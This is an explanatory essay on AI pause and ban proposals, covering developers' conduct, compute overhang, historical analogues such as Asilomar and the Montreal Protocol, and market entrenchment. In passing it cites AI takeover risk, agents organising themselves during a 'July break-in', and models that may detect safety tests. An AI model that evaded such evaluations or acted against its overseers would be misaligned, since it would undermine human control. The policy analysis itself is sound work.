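A conditional ban prohibits an activity but also gives developers a reason to meet its conditions. That reason is weak if they think they can't meet them. The September bill's permanent ban on superintelligence gives developers no such reason.

A pause can also include a plan for the staff it idles. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving defends one such plan in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (November 2026), a reply to a post by the blogger Scott Alexander against companies pausing alone. In the version he defends, a leading company stops its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments too. It moves the staff to alignment and product work instead of firing them, and resumes training if its pause doesn't lead others to pause. Irving was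 writing about voluntary pauses, but a legislature could write something similar into a ban, for instance by requiring companies to give part of their idle compute to safety researchers.

None of this helps with work that stays legal. If a ban covered only superintelligence, companies could keep selling today's models to employers, schools and police forces with no more care than before. They might even become less careful. A company that can't compete by training a bigger model could compete by giving its existing agents more access to customers' computers, and nothing in the ban would discourage that. The argument is most convincing here, and supporters of a ban have little reply except that they want other laws as well.

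Development elsewhere is a harder case, because a ban in one country might change what another country does. Carlsmith illustrates this with a simple game. If a country builds superintelligence while its rival holds back, the risk of human extinction is 50%. If the rival builds it first, the risk is 60%, and if neither rushes, it eventually falls to 10%. A country that expects its rival to rush should rush too, because 50% is better than 60% and it would rather shape the aftermath itself. But a country that expects its rival to hold back would add 40 percentage points of risk by rushing, which may well be too much to accept for the sake of winning.

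Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. It differs from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating no matter what the other does. In a stag hunt, one side's believable promise to hold back can be enough to make the other hold back too. But as Carlsmith acknowledges, a government that doesn't believe in the danger will see no reason to cooperate, and its rivals may have to plan for that. A domestic ban might therefore improve conduct abroad, but only if foreign governments already share some of the fear behind it.

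### "Pause to do what?"

In *Pause AI Development NOW*, published on 3 September, Sanders (2026) quoted the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on how OpenAI's agents had organised themselves during the July break-in. But Patel disagreed with calls for an immediate pause. Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026) reports his reply that it would "increase the risk of AI takeover", and that anyone who wants a pause should be able to explain its purpose.

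Patel said he would support a pause just before an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems take over AI research and improve one another very quickly. The pause's purpose would be to make sure that the systems about to start the explosion were well monitored, aligned, and capable of aligning their successors. He objected to using up a pause before then.

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. Speaking for himself in Patel's November podcast interview, *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down. He wants AI companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. Without that protection, he argues, China might steal the technology partway through an intelligence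 explosion, and American companies would then have to keep racing even if their own models showed warning signs.

An advantage of this answer is that outsiders could check when the job was done, for example by hiring experts to try to steal the weights. But Christiano, as Mowshowitz (2026) summarises him in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, argues for pausing until both security and alignment are ready, and alignment is much harder to check. He thinks that no current approach, on its own, has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

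Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would use the time for diplomacy. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American developers would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland expects that it will take many years to make the risk very small, far longer than the American lead. He sees the pause as a way to start negotiations, so it doesn't matter much to him if the first months produce no new safety research.

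Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose enhancing human intelligence first and leaving alignment to the enhanced researchers, because they don't think even today's best researchers can solve it. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade if it relies on changing biological brains, because someone has to invent the methods, the enhanced people have to grow up or recover, and then they have to do the research.

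An older essay, *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, lists safety research, philosophy, field-building and policy work as things people could do during a pause. These are worthwhile, but a law against training models doesn't make any of them happen. Someone has to pay for the research, let outside scientists use strong models, and keep researchers from leaving for other jobs while development is paused.

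Patel is also right that a year's pause may be more useful at some times than at others. Few people work on alignment and they are slow compared with machines, so a year in which capable AI systems do much of the research could achieve more than a year without them. There might also be a political reason to pause later. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a podcast debate between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, Patel (2026) highlights the worry that if AI development paused now, people still wouldn't understand what was at stake.

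Waiting is risky because a company that intends to pause just before its models can take over AI research has to recognise that last safe moment itself, with competitors close behind and with tests that the models may detect. If Christiano is even roughly right about the odds, that moment could come within months. Patel's question is a good reason to demand a plan from Sanders, but anyone who proposes pausing later needs a plan just as much.

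### What restraint can supply

Carlsmith's essay distinguishes three abilities, which he calls "security factors", that arguments about bans tend to conflate. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous the next step would be. Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it. A ban is a form of capability restraint. It can give researchers time to work on the other two, but it doesn't improve them by itself.

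How long a pause is worthwhile depends on how quickly it reduces the risk from AI. Carlsmith first considers an idealised pause that everybody obeys and that ends at a sensible moment. Even this pause has a downside if safe superintelligence would cure diseases and prevent other disasters. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75%, die each year. He puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, at about 0.1%. If safe superintelligence would eliminate both these deaths and this risk, a year's delay is worthwhile when it cuts the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, depending on how one weighs the people alive now against the future of civilisation.

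Patel's question can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose the risk of losing control of superintelligence is 20%, and a year of safety research would reduce it to 18%. Waiting is clearly worth it. If progress later slows until another year would reduce the risk by only 0.05 percentage points, waiting is no longer worth it, even if the remaining risk is uncomfortably high. If nobody does any safety research during the pause, it has drawbacks from the first day and no such reduction in risk to offset them.

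The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar calculation counting only people alive today and concluded that a slowdown of a few years is about the most that would benefit them. Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's death rate is too high and that leaving out future generations is a serious moral omission. He expects that a wise and well-coordinated world would wait at least several years. But he also criticises supporters of restraint who would keep a ban until someone had a formal proof of safety or almost every expert agreed. This criticism may apply to the Statement on Superintelligence, which demands broad scientific consensus, depending on how broad that consensus must be.

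He would rather have a system that applies at each new level of capability than one long pause after which the race resumes unchanged. Such a system needs what he calls "red-lighting", which stops development, and "green-lighting", which lets the next step go ahead once it is safe enough. This kind of regulation is fairly familiar within one country. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft but doesn't build them, and manufacturers can show it their designs without showing them to each other.

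Approving AI development as safe is much harder between rival countries. To judge whether an American model is safe, an international authority might need to study the methods behind it, and the American government would assume that some of the inspectors were passing those methods to Beijing. If China also had a secret AI project, each approval could strengthen it. A treaty that only stops everyone from developing AI avoids this problem, but it has no way to let anyone continue.

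Carlsmith supports restraint, so his list of its drawbacks is hard to dismiss as an opponent's exaggeration. He worries most about concentration of power, especially if countries merge their AI work into a single project or if one country enforces the rules through overwhelming military strength. He also worries that democracies could lose ground to authoritarian states. A long delay exposes everyone to other dangers for longer, and a clumsy attempt at restraint could cause a political backlash without making anyone safer. The effort could also fail, when it might have done more good elsewhere. He still thinks restraint is worth serious effort, but he also thinks the drawbacks could come to outweigh the benefits even while some risk from misaligned AI remains.

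### The overhang argument

Carlsmith also lists a drawback that would directly affect the quality of development. If people keep making chips and inventing better training methods during a ban, the first models after it could be far more capable than the last ones before it. This unused stock of chips and methods is called an overhang. Patel raised the problem in September when he warned that computing infrastructure would continue to accumulate during a halt.

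Suppose, as an illustration, that the largest training run before a ban has a size of 1. Each year, the number of chips available for one run doubles, and better methods double what each chip achieves, so the largest possible run grows fourfold. Without a ban, developers would train models of size 4, 16 and 64 over the next three years, and people could learn from each before the next arrived. With a three-year ban on training alone, nobody would build anything larger than 1 until the ban ended, and then someone could go straight to 64. That model would arrive no later than it would have without the ban, but people would have lost the chance to learn from the models of size 4 and 16 first.

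*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends moving slowly through a "critical window" of capabilities, the range in which efforts to reduce risk achieve the most, and adjusting the slowdown as evidence comes in. A halt that comes too early could instead send developers through that window in one jump. That would be bad for anticipation and responsiveness, since people would have to foresee the effects of a system quite unlike any they had used.

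The usual reply is that a ban can cover more than training. On the same invented assumptions, this is what would be possible after three years:

| What the ban covers | Growth in chips | Growth from better methods | Largest possible run when it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training only | 8 times | 8 times | 64 |
| Training and new chips | None | 8 times | 8 |
| Training, new chips and most research | None | 2 times | 2 |

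Legislators can also control how a ban ends. If developers could at most quadruple the size of their runs each year after the first ban in the table, they would reach 64 in the sixth year instead of the third, with runs of 4 and 16 along the way. But somebody would have to enforce that limit after the ban ended, which would be regulation rather than a ban.

Growth during a ban would probably be slower than the table's first row shows. Researchers need large amounts of compute for their experiments, so halting big projects would also slow improvements in their methods. The effect on investment matters even more. wolajacy expects a pause to break the momentum of investment and cause an AI winter, a long period in which funding dries up, and gives this as a reason not to pause. But if investors stop paying for chips, the stockpile will be much smaller, which makes it difficult to argue that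 a pause would cause both a severe winter and a severe overhang.

Stopping research is the least realistic part of the reply. Inspectors can look for advanced chips, which come from a few companies with very specialised equipment, and for large data centers, which use a lot of power. Research is harder to detect, because a better algorithm can be a few pages of mathematics. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. He therefore thinks limits on compute could hold for a few years, but doubts that a pause could last for decades.

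Governments could try to watch the researchers instead. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) describes a panel in November at which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called for a pause. The technology entrepreneur Max Hodak then said that a training ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state". This seems exaggerated for a ban enforced only by counting chips in large data centers, but it is much closer to the truth for a ban on research. Carlsmith, who is far more sympathetic to restraint, also finds the surveillance needed to rule out secret algorithmic work extremely frightening. A ban has to intrude more on what people think and write if it is to prevent an overhang more completely.

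Some people accept the overhang and still favour stopping. *We're not ready*, an essay on pauses and responsible scaling, calls an American moratorium on larger training runs "probably a good thing" even if it did not slow hardware production or improvements in algorithms. That makes sense if the years before the jump are valuable enough. In the invented example, society would have three years to secure its computers, write laws and study models of size 1. Whether that made up for never having seen models of size 4 or 16 would depend on how much people would have learned from them.

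The same disagreement arises over a moratorium on creating digital minds, which Caviola and Saad (2025) define as computer systems capable of subjective experience. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, they asked 67 experts about postponing the creation of such minds until 2040. Opinion leaned slightly in favour. Supporters wanted time to prepare, while opponents feared that a moratorium would delay safety measures and that people would end up creating digital minds when more was at stake.

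### Necessary without being sufficient

Even committed supporters of a halt don't claim that it would be enough. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want the world to build the ability to halt frontier AI development, and eventually to halt it until the field has "justified confidence" that it can continue without catastrophe, which they think could take decades. Yet their paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), lists "Not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of a halt. They still prefer it to the alternatives because they see no other course that keeps the risk of losing control low.

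Preferring a ban makes sense if making AI safe takes longer than competition allows. Suppose researchers need five years to learn how to control a system that the leading company can build in two. Audits, public consultation and liability may improve how the company behaves during those two years, but the researchers would still be three years short unless something stopped or slowed the company. If they need only one year, a ban is unnecessary and has drawbacks without benefits.

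Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much extra time is needed. Amodei has argued that even one or two more years would help, while Lifland thinks the world needs many. Nobody can settle this today, and Carlsmith suggests preparing for either answer by "building the brakes", meaning creating the ability to stop before it is clear whether stopping will be necessary. He also rejects the view that safety researchers should give up technical work and campaign only for a ban. In the five-year case, the extra three years would be useless if the researchers had spent them campaigning.

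Those who want a ban need to say who will do and pay for the safety work, and what rules will apply to the models that stay in use. If people want responsible development without a ban, they need to say whether a regulator could refuse every application until someone knows how to make the next model safe.

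## What past bans did to people's conduct

Technologies that governments or scientists have already restricted provide one test of the claim that a ban leaves conduct unchanged. For each, the questions are whether people obeyed the ban, whether anyone could check, what other measures were in place, and how those still working behaved.

The seven cases chosen here can show how a ban changed people's behaviour, or why it didn't, but they can't show how often bans succeed. Historians and journalists write more about bans that worked unusually well or failed badly than about dull ones that everybody obeyed. A ban can also look successful because nobody has discovered the violations. A count of successes and failures would mostly reflect which cases were chosen.

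### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University joined other DNA to the genome of a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents, and colleagues worried about his plan to put the result into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter, which had no legal force, asking researchers everywhere to hold off on the most worrying experiments, such as giving bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics.

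The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes how this moratorium ended. In February 1975, Berg and his colleagues brought 150 scientists, along with lawyers and 16 journalists, to Asilomar in California for four days to decide whether to lift the moratorium and on what conditions. They concluded, though not unanimously, that the research should go ahead under strict guidelines. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued the guidelines in July 1976. They required stricter precautions for experiments expected to be more dangerous and still banned a few.

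As far as anyone knows, scientists obeyed the moratorium, although nobody inspected their laboratories. The field was small, and anyone who violated the moratorium would have had trouble publishing the results. Once the guidelines existed, the NIH could also withdraw funding. Competition still tempted people to cut corners. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing to clone the rat insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The researchers later destroyed the clones and repeated the work with approved bacterial DNA.

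The biologists' 1974 pause is probably the best case for supporters of a pause, because the people who called for it also planned how it would end. Their letter proposed an international meeting to discuss the hazards, so they could have answered Patel's question, "Pause to do what?", before anyone stopped work. They also kept learning, and when the accidents they feared didn't happen, the NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978. In the responsible innovation framework's terms, they did well at anticipation and responsiveness.

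The 1970s moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments and the rules that followed did worse at including the public. Most of the people deciding were scientists who wanted to do the experiments, and critics have since faulted them for treating the risks as purely technical. Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, got a say only because their city council insisted on it. In 1976 the council halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a board of local citizens studied them, then allowed them with extra conditions. Business interests were also involved early. Stanford began patenting the technique during the moratorium, and the biotechnology company Genentech was founded in 1976. The NIH guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money.

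### The Biological Weapons Convention

In November 1969 the United States announced the end of its biological weapons programme, and it destroyed its stocks over the next few years. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), Britain proposed a treaty whose draft banned research and provided for on-site inspections, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. The resulting convention, which countries began signing in April 1972, forbids them to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons but, unlike the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, has no inspectors.

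The Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its own programme at the end of 1971, a few months before signing the treaty. So the Soviet Union was already planning to break the treaty when it joined. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities for research, development and production. At least seven or eight plants stood in reserve and could together have made thousands of tons of agents within a year. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biological Weapons* estimates that the programme employed 25,000 to 32,000 people at its peak. Some of them made pathogens deadlier and harder to treat by using the new techniques of molecular genetics, whose risks the scientists at Asilomar were debating.

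Anyone judging the treaty by the public record in 1985 could reasonably have called it a success. Western governments had little proof of the Soviet programme until the director of a major facility defected in October 1989. American and British leaders and officials then pressed Moscow to stop up to fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme but denied it existed. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it in 1992 under American pressure, and Russia agreed that year to open its military laboratories, but talks on access failed in 1996. Three of the laboratories were still closed when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

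Without inspections, a country that obeyed could not prove that it had. After the 1969 announcement, American agencies used a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence, falsely, that a secret US programme was continuing. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that this didn't influence the decision to cheat, but the Soviet Union had no way of checking the story. The United States really had stopped its programme, years before the treaty, and the Soviet Union expanded its own anyway. Carlsmith's stag hunt offers some hope that one country's restraint will lead its rival to hold back too, and this case is a counterexample.

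Inspections might not have been enough either. About half the staff at Biopreparat, the supposedly civilian agency that ran much of the programme, worked on cures and antidotes, and a plant that makes vaccines can look a lot like one that makes weapons.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft AI agreement includes both inspections and a ban on research. Including them from the start may matter a great deal, since countries find it hard to add them later. According to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), countries put verification of the weapons treaty back on their agenda in 2022 after a 21-year deadlock. In August 2026, with only a December session left, they were still working out what future discussions of verification might cover. Italy's ambassador warned that the whole process could implode without an agreement.

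### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, chiefly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. It began as limits and later became a ban. According to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*, countries first agreed to freeze or reduce production on a timetable, then decided in 1990 to aim for a complete phase-out by 2000. Developing countries got extra time, and help from a shared fund. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, so that manufacturers couldn't escape the rules by moving production abroad.

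It helped that DuPont, the world's dominant CFC producer, stood to gain from international rules, so it could comply without becoming more public-spirited. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that CFCs were becoming less profitable and that the rules offered DuPont and a few other producers more profitable markets for alternatives. They also give weight to the discovery of the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation.

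Governments report their own CFC production, but the gases eventually reach the atmosphere, where scientists can measure them. NOAA (2021), the US agency that monitors the atmosphere, reports that these measurements exposed a violation. Governments had reported that CFC production stopped by the start of 2010, so the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere should have been falling faster. By 2013 it was falling more slowly because emissions had increased, and about half of the increase came from eastern Asia.

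Scientists announced this in 2018 and 2019. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* concludes that someone in eastern China had produced the gas after the ban, and that production fell again during 2017 and 2018. It credits "timely reporting" and action by Chinese industry and government with perhaps preventing a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery. Their effect is uncertain because some of the fall may have come before the first announcement. Even so, secret production of CFC-11 was much easier to detect than a secret weapons laboratory.

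The treaty did not make manufacturers think about harms it didn't cover. Many of them replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't deplete the ozone layer but trap a lot of heat. Governments agreed to reduce HFCs only in 2016, at a meeting in Kigali, Rwanda. People who argue against bans would expect roughly this result. But because the treaty already had regular meetings, scientific panels and a fund, governments could extend it to HFCs instead of starting again.

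The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, reports that countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. In November 2026 the parties agreed on a US$695 million fund for the next three years, but not on how to run new monitoring stations or combat illegal trade. Measured emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, still don't match what countries report. According to new research described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), emissions from chemicals used as raw materials, together with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade. The treaty largely exempts these raw materials.

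### Funding for gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function experiments give a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals. They can help scientists recognise dangerous natural strains, but an escape from the laboratory could start a pandemic. Reason (2025) recounts that in 2014 the US government paused funding for such research on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. Funding was allowed to resume in 2017 under a framework that required a health department panel to weigh the risks and benefits of the riskiest experiments. This pause, like the one in 1974, ended in something close to licensing, though it took three years.

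The government could enforce the pause because it was paying for the research, so privately funded laboratories did not have to comply. It is harder to tell whether the new system made scientists more careful. Only a handful of projects reached the panel in its first years, which could mean that few were dangerous or that officials weren't referring the dangerous ones.

The rules did not last. A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and institutions had prepared to follow it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. They missed the deadline, and the new policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, appeared on 28 July 2026. It prohibits federal funding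 for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research. It also says that in some clear cases nobody should do such research anywhere, "in any circumstance". Infection Control Today (2026) quotes experts who accept strict safeguards but worry that ending carefully regulated research could harm public health.

This is discouraging for anyone who hopes an AI pause would lead to stable regulation. The 2014 pause gave officials time to write rules, but a later government was free to replace them with a prohibition, and another could reverse that. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that the new policy replaces a limited list of pathogens with an approach based on what the research could lead to. This covers dangers that a list would miss, but scientists have to predict the result of an experiment before doing it. AI laws share this difficulty.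 For example, the Sanders-Casar bill would forbid traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, so engineers would have to make similar predictions.

### Gene-edited babies

Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the child can pass on. By 2015 many countries had banned its use in pregnancies. In December of that year the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that going ahead would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety issues and there was broad societal consensus. These conditions closely resemble the two in the Statement on Superintelligence.

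In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to protect them from HIV. Chinese guidelines prohibited this but carried no serious penalties. A court later found that he had forged an ethics approval. Several American scientists had known about his plans, and some had tried to talk him out of them, but none had stopped him. Most people respected the scientific consensus against heritable editing, but nobody had the job of enforcing it, and one small team was able to break it.

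A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China responded to the violation by making it a specific crime to implant edited embryos. In 2019 Berg and other scientists called for governments to adopt a moratorium. A third edited child was born from He's work. No further births had come to light by the mid-2020s, but American startups were by then raising money to develop the technique.

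Expecting AI to follow the same course would be risky. The gene editing harmed at most three children, so governments could still tighten the rules afterwards. People who fear superintelligence think the first violation of an AI ban could leave no chance to do that. He Jiankui also announced his work because he expected praise, whereas a government or company with a secret AI project might have good reason to keep quiet.

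### Italy's block on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023, objecting that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models. The ban was conditional, and the service returned in late April after OpenAI met the conditions. OpenAI published more about how it used personal data, gave Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data in training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. The ban changed how the company behaved, although the changes were small and OpenAI knew exactly what it had to do.

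The sudden block also let economists measure how losing the tool affected people. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared the change in Italian users' activity with the change in Austria and France over the same days. This comparison would remove the effect of any drop shared by all three countries, such as one caused by the approach of Easter.

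The paper's abstract reports that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days of the block. Output here means releases, which are finished versions of a program that others can download. On a typical day, about 2.4% of users who listed an employer or other organisation made a release, and the block lowered this share by an estimated 1.2 percentage points. Their total activity did not change significantly. There was no significant effect on users who listed no organisation, or on either group over the next three business days.

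A newer version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), replaces this one and reaches quite different conclusions. It used data on more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and looked at a wider range of work. It found no significant effect on overall output, though Italian users resolved fewer of the problems reported in their software. Less experienced users became about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two business days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. This may be because ChatGPT had been giving beginners wrong answers that they couldn't recognise, or because it had been distracting them.

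These results are fragile. The researchers counted anyone who opened an account in 2017 or later as "less experienced", which would include some veterans who joined late. *Beyond Code (2025)*, another study of the block, estimates that productivity fell by 8.7% immediately afterwards. With estimates this far apart, the safest conclusion is that the block had no large, lasting effect on programmers' work. Programmers could still use rival chatbots and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, so the studies can't show what losing all such tools would do.

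Users quickly looked for ways round the block. The simplest was a virtual private network (VPN), which can make someone in Milan appear to be in another country. In the 2023 version of their paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky used data from other EU countries to estimate how many Italians would have searched for VPNs without the block. On a scale where 100 is the highest level of interest during the period, searches were 52 points above that estimate on the first working day and about 21 points above it on average that week. The number of people using hard-to-detect entry points to Tor, a network that hides users' locations, rose by nearly 10%. OpenAI obeyed the order, but some of its users probably kept using ChatGPT throughout.

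### Police and facial recognition

In 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban its police and other departments from using facial recognition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *San Francisco Bans Facial Recognition Technology Amidst Wave of Government Scrutiny* (2019) quotes the ordinance, which made it unlawful for them to "obtain, retain, access, or use" the technology or any information obtained from it. Private companies could still use it. Within three years at least 16 more municipalities had passed similar bans, according to EFF, a digital rights group that supports such bans because it believes government use of the technology can't be separated from its harms.

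Some officers in San Francisco and Austin, Texas, which both ban police use of facial recognition, asked other agencies to run the searches for them, according to police documents reviewed by The Washington Post. Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others* reports that San Francisco police made at least five requests, to a regional intelligence centre and the police in neighbouring Daly City, and got no matches. Austin police made 13. According to FindBiometrics' *Police Circumvent FRT Bans by Asking Neighbors for Help*, several arrests followed in Austin, and the San Francisco department said it had faced no consequences from the city. San Francisco's ordinance also covers information obtained from the technology, so officers there can't claim that they used a loophole.

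Still, five known requests in about five years is a small number for a large police department. Others may have gone unrecorded, and San Francisco's former district attorney, Chesa Boudin, said police were using the technology without admitting it. But even if the true figure were ten times higher, the ban would probably have prevented most of the searches officers would otherwise have made.

The searches that did happen may have been less accountable than legal ones. A department that is allowed to use facial recognition can log each search, require a supervisor to approve it and tell the defendant's lawyer about it. An officer who breaks a ban has good reason to avoid all of these steps. This is some of the best evidence that a ban can hinder responsible conduct, though it concerns a few officers and doesn't show that the public would have been better off without the ban.

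Virginia and New Orleans both replaced bans on police use of facial recognition with conditions on its use, the opposite of what happened with gain-of-function research. In 2021 Virginia barred local police from using the technology without the legislature's permission, but the next year it allowed them to use it subject to accuracy standards and public reporting. New Orleans banned it in 2020, then in 2022 let police use it to investigate violent crimes.

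### How frontier AI compares

How much we can learn about AI from these cases depends on how many people had to comply, how visible the activity was, how much money was at stake, and whether there was a substitute.

| Case | Who had to comply | Visibility | Money at stake at the time | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | A small scientific field | Low until publication | Little | Less risky experiments |
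| Biological weapons | Governments | Low | Little | Other weapons |
| CFCs | A few large producers and many users | High, through the atmosphere | A lot, but falling profits | Other chemicals |
| Gain-of-function research | Federally funded laboratories | High to the funder | Little | Safer experiments, in part |
| Heritable gene editing | Any skilled laboratory with access to a clinic | Low | Little | Embryo screening, for most couples |
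| ChatGPT in Italy | One company | High for the company, low for users | A fast-growing business | Other chatbots |
| Police facial recognition | City departments | Low | Little for the police | Slower detective work |
| Frontier AI training | A few companies and governments | High for large runs, low for research | Enormous | Narrow AI tools, in part |

CFCs are the closest match on the first two features. A few companies train frontier models, and they need data centers that are hard to hide. But DuPont had newer products to sell, while an AI company that gave up frontier models might have nothing comparable to offer its investors. Narrow tools, such as those that predict protein shapes, can't replace an agent that does a programmer's whole job. A ban on frontier training would therefore meet far more resistance than the Montreal Protocol did, and a company that cheated would have much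 more to gain.

The Italian block shows little about whether people could evade a ban on training new models, because a VPN can give someone access to an existing chatbot but not the tens of thousands of chips needed to train the next one. The block is more relevant to bans on using or possessing models that people already have, such as the one in the Sanders-Casar bill.

The cases also weaken the argument that a ban does nothing except stop an activity. In Italy the regulator's conditions changed OpenAI's behaviour, and the biologists' moratorium led directly to rules for their work. In both cases, someone had decided what should happen before the activity resumed. The argument is much stronger against a ban with no inspections or penalties, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, under which a government that wanted to continue could do so in secret.

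An AI ban would also become harder to enforce over time. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Carlsmith cites, a training run that needs 30,000 chips today would need only seven or eight after eight years. Inspectors could start by watching a few large companies, as with CFCs. But unless the ban also restricted research, the problem would become more like gene editing, where any small team could break the rules.

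## Whether a ban favours the companies already ahead

Critics of an AI ban object that it would cause entrenchment, meaning that it would make the companies already ahead harder to catch or challenge. They expect today's leading AI companies to gain from a ban much as DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, stood to gain from the rules that ended CFCs. Judging this objection requires comparing a ban with what would have happened without one. If a company leads for ten years under a ban but would have led anyway, the ban did not cause its lead.

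Entrenchment can come about in four ways:

- A freeze preserves the ranking on the day it begins.
- Complying with a rule costs much the same for every company, so it weighs more on small ones.
- The leading companies help to write the rules, and shape them to suit themselves.
- A ban on releasing models leaves the strongest ones in use inside the companies that built them.

On 23 September 2026, the day Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, National Public Radio reported critics' claim that a slowdown among the largest AI companies could consolidate those companies' power just as many others were trying to catch up (Allyn, 2026, *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*). The critics could be right if legislators design the slowdown so that it also stops smaller companies, or if they attach rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Otherwise, slowing the largest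 companies would normally help the smaller ones catch up.

### A freeze or a ceiling

Newspapers might well use "a ban on more powerful AI" for both a freeze on all progress and a ceiling on ability, but the two affect the leading company differently. Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 on some scale of ability, a follower's scores 80, and each company gains 10 points a year. If a law stops both companies from improving their models, the gap stays at 20 while the law lasts. If the law instead sets a ceiling at 100, the leader has to stop but the follower can continue, and it catches up in two years.

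Even the freeze doesn't widen the gap in this example. With no law at all, the two companies would be at 120 and 100 after two years, which is still 20 points apart. The freeze takes away the follower's chance of doing better than that, and whether the follower had such a chance depends on how fast each company was improving. This is the gap after two years on three different assumptions:

| Points gained each year | No law | Freeze | Ceiling at 100 |
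|---|---|---|---|
| Leader 10, follower 10 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Leader 10, follower 15 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Leader 20, follower 10 | 40 | 20 | 0 |

The freeze helps the leader only in the second row, where the follower was catching up. In the third row it helps the follower, which would otherwise have fallen further behind.

It is hard to say which row is closest to the truth. Experts put Chinese models six to 12 months behind the American leaders, according to NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*. The best open-weight models were about as far behind in late 2025. These gaps seem to fit the first row, but outsiders can only compare released models, and the leaders have stronger ones they haven't released. If AI now does much of the work of improving AI, as METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests, the company with the best model is also best equipped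 to improve it, which makes the third row more likely.

The proposals differ a good deal in what they would let the leaders keep. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement would cap new training runs far below today's largest but let companies keep offering existing models. On the invented scale, it might stop all new models at 60 while the leader kept its 100 and the follower its 80. A newcomer could never legally build anything as good as what the older companies were already selling. This is a very clear case of entrenchment, though someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone will consider that a minor drawback.

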